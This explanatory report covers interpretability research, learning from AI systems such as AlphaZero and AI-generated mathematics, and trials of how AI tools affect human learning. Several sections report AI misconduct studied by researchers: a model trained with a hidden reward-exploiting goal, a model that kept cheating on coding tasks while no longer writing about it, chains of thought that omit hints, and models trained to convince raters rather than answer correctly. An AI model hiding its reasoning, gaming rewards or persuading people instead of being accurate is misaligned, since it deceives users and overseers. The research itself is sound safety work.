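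Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend a lot on which responses researchers count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If he counts only strong activity, about 97 per cent of the neurons he has examined closely have a unifying theme, though those samples were small. He regards the 90 per cent as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

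### The companion paper and outside tests

In a technical companion paper published on 10 November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neuron activity in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others.

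Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since the description "ships" would be enough to distinguish a passage about the *Titanic* from a recipe. In a stricter test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its activity with activity predicted from the description, one word at a time. At high levels of activity, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This is impressive evidence for the descriptions, because vague or merely plausible ones would not help with that task.

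Some neurons have several roles, according to Tigges and colleagues. One neuron has a role related to Colorado and a rare second role related to tornadoes. A description that missed such a rare role would still be accurate on average, even if the role concerned deception.

Outside researchers soon checked parts of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not include the name. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing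 many neurons, though most of those neurons are related to the fact.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs in order to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Across 23 open models, larger models generally needed a smaller share but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each word or word fragment. The 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues reported also leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent.

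A person who looked at each of those 286,000 neurons for one second would need more than three days to account for a single word. Clear neurons would make the work much easier, but a larger model would still require more of it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how well the methods work on private models.

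### Nanda, Hilton and Potts

Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its example neurons still look to him like they have more than one meaning. More broadly, he worries that nobody can guarantee a complete picture. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

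Even if the V-shape neuron detects Vs, nobody can tell from that neuron alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car. The network must use other neurons to decide, so giving each neuron a clearer meaning moves some of the difficulty of explaining the network to the connections between neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a calculation may involve far more than two neurons. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* also describes patterns across many neurons in which days of the week and months form circles, much like the numbers in the addition networks.

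Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his complaint that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. There is no agreed way to measure that share, so his figure is best read as an expert's judgement. It doesn't contradict the 90 per cent figure, because a researcher who is right about nine neurons in ten will rarely be right about every neuron in a long calculation.

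Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. In October, that fairly described much of the evidence about language models. It is less fair since the companion paper, which tested descriptions by intervening on neurons, but Potts is right that labels alone don't explain how neurons work together.

Cammarata concedes that some people have taken his claims too far, that he hasn't found a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. But he thinks that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword, where each answer limits what its neighbours can be. Neurons in larger models are more specific and so easier to recognise, and he suspects that this may make mapping a whole network easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception. He calls the most hopeful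 version of this argument highly speculative. Researchers could test the argument by checking whether each new part of a network takes less work to explain than the last.

### Using AI to study AI

People couldn't build such a map by hand. At five minutes per neuron, one researcher working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to describe GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. In 2025, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. It proposed using AI agents to sort and label the parts of models, so that explanation could grow with computing power.

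Agents can make mistakes or mislead people, and METR's investigators couldn't be confident they would notice if GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them about the Hugging Face attack. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can often check an agent's claims by experiment. If an agent says that a passage will activate a neuron, a computer can measure whether it does. Such checks are less useful when the agent chooses which neurons to examine, since it might describe a million correctly and leave out the ones that matter.

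A paper Anthropic published in July 2026 applies the idea of a global workspace to language models. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that many specialised processes in the brain run at once without awareness, and that people become conscious of whatever a central workspace makes available to all of these processes. If a language model had a similar workspace, people could watch a small part of its activity and learn much of what it was using to reason, whether or not the model was conscious. They would still miss any calculation that never entered the workspace.

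### Searching for planted goals

To test whether interpretability can catch a dangerous model, researchers need one whose fault they already know. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores models during training. For example, the system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They gave the model to four teams that didn't know this goal. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal within three days, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and didn't find the goal.

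This is the clearest evidence that access to a model's insides can help people find a fault, though the three teams also had the training data, which the fourth lacked. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same problem on its own in 13 per cent of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

Neurons may help with such audits too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models' neurons before and after training that gave the models hidden behaviours, and the differences helped an auditor identify those behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which tests of the models' answers alone might not have revealed. But the neurons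 were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found the same with sparse autoencoders.

A planted goal is probably easier to find than one that develops by accident. Researchers plant it through a separate round of training, which may leave unusually clear traces in the weights or the data, and the auditors know there is something to find. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the company doesn't know whether the model has no fault or the audit missed one.

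### Chains of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, takes much less time than tracing its neurons, but that text may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

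Models can also leave out important reasons. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time. The same year, OpenAI's researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote that it intended to cheat on a programming task. The model learned to stop writing about cheating but continued to cheat.

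Even so, chains of thought had helped people notice cheating, recognise when models judged that a task might be a test and investigate the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chains of thought had become harder to monitor. If neurons become easier to read while written reasoning becomes less informative, people may learn more about individual calculations but lose their quickest way of finding out what goal a model is pursuing over a long task.

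### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Anthropic hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems a frontier model has. When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can count how often auditors find it. All three teams with full access found it, which is promising, but a single model with a single planted goal can't establish reliability. An agent was far from reliable, finding the goal in 13 per cent of attempts.

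By the end of November 2026, researchers could explain selected steps in a model's reasoning, describe many individual neurons well enough to predict when they would be strongly active, and sometimes find a hidden goal. No published method came close to detecting most problems in a frontier model, and that target looked unlikely to be met in the 13 months that remained. Amodei's separate bet that dependable diagnosis would arrive between 2030 and 2035 still seemed plausible, particularly if Cammarata is right that each explanation makes the next one easier. Better evidence would come from repeatedly auditing models as large as the ones companies sell, some with several faults and some with none, without telling the auditors which are which.

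## Whether people can learn what machines have learned

A chess player may want to know what a program has learned about chess without caring how its neurons work. In *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine* (2018), Strogatz complained that AlphaZero seemed to have discovered important principles of the game but couldn't share them. If people can learn such principles, AI's discoveries could add to human understanding instead of outpacing it.

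### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores how the game might continue. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

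The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was expected to score about 68 per cent against the other, so an idea that AlphaZero learned late in training might explain the disagreement. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with lines that its search had rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a fixed weighting of the network's neurons, and used an optimisation program to look for a weighting that scored the chosen line above the rejected ones at every step, while keeping the weights small and mostly zero. For example, if one neuron tracked how much space White had, and the chosen lines always gave White more space than the rejected ones, a weighting on that neuron alone would be enough.

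Many of these concepts were familiar to people or applied only to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this student network on some of the positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a second student that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so general practice did not explain all of its improvement. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

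They then took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and recorded the network's activity on each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activity on AlphaZero's games. This eliminated another 27.1 per cent, so 17 or 18 in every thousand original concepts survived both stages. The second filter can only show that an idea is rare in human games, and a grandmaster might still know it.

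The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion the following year. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give percentages for each player without naming them, and these correspond to the following scores:

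| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But all of them saw AlphaZero's calculations, so there was no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues ruled out the latter for the student networks by training some on random positions, but they didn't do the same for the grandmasters. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

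The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop where a pawn could attack it, and moved it back once the pawn had advanced. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square it would retreat to, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained how White could use the advanced pawn to open an attack. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, and solved two of the next four.

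On another concept, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and missed one afterwards, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster probably hadn't learned it. The study makes it likely that top players can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned. It can't show how much, because the players saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

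Go players have had years to learn from machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the program KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. It scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scored 97 out of 100.

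The quality of human play in Go hardly changed for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other very strong programs appeared over the next year or so.

Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move tends to come later as more games are recorded, but after 2016 it came earlier. Before then, new moves had scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new moves by about 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09.

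Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved, and new moves among them still came earlier.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the answers. These moves improved too.
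- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. The replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves by an AI program to the records, as if it had made them just before AlphaGo's victory. Players' moves still became more original, so they weren't just copying sequences from AI games.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. But a player can also remember what sort of move the programs favour, or a move that KataGo ranks second and another program ranks first, without knowing why it is good. The records contain only moves, so they show that players can apply something they learned to new positions, but not whether the players could explain it.

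KataGo also misjudges some positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses, and found that KataGo could miss the danger to a large group of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned from that program how to exploit the weakness, and in 2023 he used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

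### What mathematicians want from a proof

A good move helps a Go player win even if she can't explain it, but mathematicians usually want more than a correct answer. The four-colour theorem is the classic example.

Part of the proof of the four-colour theorem is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, merge it with a neighbour and colour the smaller map with four colours. Then put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the map didn't need five colours after all.

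Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe found an argument that works for four neighbours, but his argument for five contained a mistake that nobody noticed for 11 years. Appel and Haken replaced this case with a long list of arrangements of countries. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one arrangement on the list, and used a computer to check that none can occur in such a map. In the 1990s, four other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer. So mathematicians understand the strategy, but after fifty years nobody has found a proof that a person could reasonably check by hand.

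William Thurston, a Fields medalist, discussed the theorem in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He thought the controversy over the computer proof reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He wrote that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they were not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

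Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. Early in his career he proved results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than he explained the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject because they thought he was finishing it off. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many people joined him.

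### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI repeated Thurston's early mistake on a much larger scale. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it published manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

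Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34 per cent, have code that a proof checker could verify. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematics papers amid errors and questions") reports such code for about 42 per cent of the main results. The difference may be because OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs. On either count, mathematicians would have to check more than half the results themselves.

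On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a mistaken sign, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. None of the three had a formal proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

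Many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long, and their quality varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some as AI garbage. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

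Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, made more progress with a manuscript related to the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie on a line at 1/2, and the manuscript claims that none lies beyond 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that by 22 October, 16 days after the release, Dunn believed the manuscript was correct, though he and others were still checking it. The argument uses techniques that he had helped to develop, and most of the other manuscripts won't have a reader so well prepared. He also had the unusual advantage of a manuscript that people had edited to make it readable.

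Mathematicians can explain a machine's proof quickly when enough of them concentrate on it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day of the announcement, verifying the argument and putting it into terms other mathematicians could use. To do this, they had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument. Assigning nine different experts to each of the 372 groups of results would require 3,348 people.

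A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper explains it. On 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, doesn't match its formal proof. Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who spent four weeks studying the paper to learn why the formal proof works would have been studying a different argument. Mathematicians can't yet study OpenAI's later 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, because the company is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it.

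The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge developed with Claude is even harder to learn from. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000. If so, someone could read it at a line a second in 21 hours instead of 197 days, although they would still have only code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

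Alpöge can already explain part of the argument. In his announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he found a way to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar setting for the full problem. He says Claude then went far beyond what he could do, and he expects others to simplify the proof massively.

Soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, twenty-eight Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University puts part of the blame on mathematicians for giving people credit for solving problems, even though solutions are only a proxy for understanding. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops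 and conferences where people can study the results. That would help, but mathematicians will have to choose which results deserve the effort.

### Physics that nobody can follow

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because physicists want to understand everything from first principles. He proposes building tools, perhaps using AI, that break a solution into manageable chunks.

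Krenn has done this by hand. His program Melvin designed an experiment with entangled photons that he couldn't at first explain. He and his colleagues eventually worked out that it relied on a technique related to an experiment from the early 1990s. They turned the technique into a general principle and used it to design other experiments.

Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to design gravitational-wave detectors, and in 2025 they published 50 designs that outperformed the best human designs in simulations. Physicists needed months to understand one of them.

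In other work, Krenn and his colleagues trained a language model to write short programs that each design a whole family of quantum experiments, such as one experiment for each number of particles. This works only if the designs follow a short rule, but a physicist can then see that rule by reading the program, though she might never guess it from a single diagram.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that scientists may come to need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them. A theory that people can follow helps them find mistakes, suggest new hypotheses and recognise where the theory stops working. Scientists who depend on AI for the explanation may lose some of these abilities even when the theory is correct.

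### AI systems as teachers

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the chess study, wants AI systems to teach people what the systems have learned. She borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, which covers the things a learner can do with help but not alone. A lesson beyond that zone will probably fail. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because AlphaZero's ideas were more likely to fall within a grandmaster's zone than a beginner's.

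Grandmasters might then teach other players, who could teach beginners. If an AI system's latest ideas are too advanced for anyone, its developers could also start by teaching ideas from an earlier version that was only slightly better than people. This would require a series of steps small enough to learn, which may not exist for some discoveries.

Chess also made Kim's task easier because players can learn from puzzles without putting an idea into words. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they couldn't explain their methods to one another.

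Conversation might help with both problems. Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and learn from its replies why it had rejected those moves. In 2025 Kim, Neel Nanda and others proposed something similar for language models. The model would work out what a person already knows, adapt its explanations, and answer her questions, and researchers would judge it by how much she came to understand. Kim and colleagues conceded that this approach was less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model might be deceptive.

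### Checking the teacher

A model that adapts to its pupil may also oversimplify to the point of being wrong, or tell her what she wants to hear. She will find this hard to notice because she doesn't yet know the subject. People already overestimate how well they understand how everyday objects such as zips work, and a smooth explanation from a chatbot could make this overconfidence worse.

Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Many developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on ratings from evaluators with limited time. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

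One safeguard is to test pupils without their teacher. The last phase of the chess study did this with new puzzles, but a pupil could do well on those even if the explanation was false in rare cases. Examiners should therefore include cases where a tempting simplification gives the wrong answer. They could also give some pupils the same practice without the explanation, to find out whether the explanation helps.

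*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, which Krenn co-wrote in 2022, proposes a test with a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to the student. The referee then questions them separately in various contexts. This would reveal a student who had only memorised phrases, but the referee must understand the theory, and for a new discovery there may be nobody qualified to referee.

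Park proposes that AI systems used for important reasoning should state their most important claims in a form that a computer can check, because fluent English can make an invalid argument persuasive. This catches faulty steps but not false assumptions. When one team tried to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture automatically, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a formal version only by assuming two of the deepest results the disproof depended on.

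A second AI model can also check an explanation, but its verdict needs checking too. When Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent results, the model labeled it a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) ("OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, but scientists have already found errors in them"). Someone who can't follow the mathematics can't tell which model is right.

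In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. They had a strong model solve school maths problems and a weaker one judge whether its solutions were correct. They rewarded the strong model sometimes for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and sometimes for wrong ones that fooled it, while the judge learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with little time to check the strong model's work became more accurate at judging the solutions it wrote when rewarded for being correct. However, the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

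## Whether working with AI raises or lowers understanding

Engelbart expected better tools to help people deal with complex problems. AI assistants are now among the tools people use most, and researchers have begun to test whether using them raises or lowers people's understanding. The results vary widely between trials.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers, most of them junior, 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Trio lets a program written in the language Python do other work while it waits, say, for a website to reply. All of the engineers had used Python at least once a week for over a year. Some had an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

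According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults. The AI users finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and several spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Those without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing these errors taught them how to debug.

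They also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted 24 of those with the assistant by how they used it:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
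| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly above the average for engineers who had no AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

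In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions many readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial shows, more narrowly, that many engineers let the assistant do the part they would have learned from when Shen and Tamkin told them a quiz was coming but urged them to work as fast as they could. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for students, who performed better with ChatGPT but retained less.

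### School mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost reports that the trial took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some pupils practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer. All of them then took a test without help.

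Compared with pupils who practised without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems but scored 17 per cent lower on the test, according to KQED. Those with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and scored about the same on the test.

These percentages are relative. If a pupil would score 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the test without AI, she would score about 44 on the practice and 25 on the test with the ordinary chatbot. With the tutor, she would score about 68 on the practice and 30 on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think that both groups with AI were learning much faster.

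Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned. People show the same kind of overconfidence about how well they understand zips and can openers.

The tutor withheld answers, but the researchers had also given it the correct solutions and told it which mistakes pupils commonly make. Without this information, the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong, so some of the harm may have come from its wrong answers.

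### Trials in which AI helped

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller built an AI tutor for an introductory physics course at Harvard and tested it on 194 students. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that students learned about twice as much from the tutor as from an active learning class, in which they worked through the material in groups with an instructor. Kestin and Miller instructed the tutor to take students through each problem one step at a time and let them try each step first.

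Other trials have found smaller benefits. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people practising algebra or statistics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none. The difference between the two kinds of hint could have been chance, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better tutor.

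A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined four studies in which 268 people practised surgical skills on simulators. Experts rated those taught by AI 0.2 points higher than those taught by people, but the reviewers had little confidence in this result. The AI-taught group reported more mental effort unrelated to the skill itself.

The trials disagree partly because they compared AI with different ways of learning. Kestin and Miller compared their tutor with a class that moved at one pace. Bastani and colleagues compared theirs with pupils practising on their own, which is already a good way to learn mathematics. The same tutor might therefore look much better in the first comparison than in the second.

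### Who does the reasoning

The most common explanation is that people learn with AI if they still have to do the reasoning themselves. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, similarly reports that AI can help students manage their own learning when its designers prevent it from giving answers and have it ask about strategy instead.

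The Turkish trial supports only half of this explanation. Pupils whose tutor withheld the answers avoided the loss, but they learned no more than pupils without AI, who also had to do their own reasoning. Doing the reasoning therefore seems to prevent the loss. For people to learn more than they would without AI, it apparently has to add something they would otherwise lack, such as an explanation when they get stuck.

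The two programmers with the highest scores let the assistant write the code first, just as those who delegated everything did, and then questioned it about the code. Two people can't establish much, but their results suggest that reasoning about an answer afterwards may work as well as producing it. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix faults spent the longest on the task and got the lowest scores, so time and effort alone don't explain the results. The high scorers tried to find out why the code worked, which fits Hills's view that a person understands a claim when she can use the connection between it and its reasons.

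A trial could directly test whether questioning AI-written code improves understanding by giving everyone the same assistant and randomly telling some people to question its code and others just to use it. Shen and Tamkin's engineers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and the two chatbots in Turkey differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of questioning.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

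These trials mostly tested people within minutes or hours, but researchers have followed doctors for longer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she looks.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season might account for some of the drop.

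*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations at first, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

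The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they neither learned nor lost anything that the researchers could detect. Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less when they had the software. A doctor who switches between working with and without the software might carry that habit into unassisted examinations, then lose it after giving up the software.

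The Norwegian evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors than for the experienced ones. The less experienced doctors began the last phase well over a year after the first, on average, and should have improved with practice in that time. The study had no group that never used AI, so it could not show whether AI slowed that improvement. Three of these doctors also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

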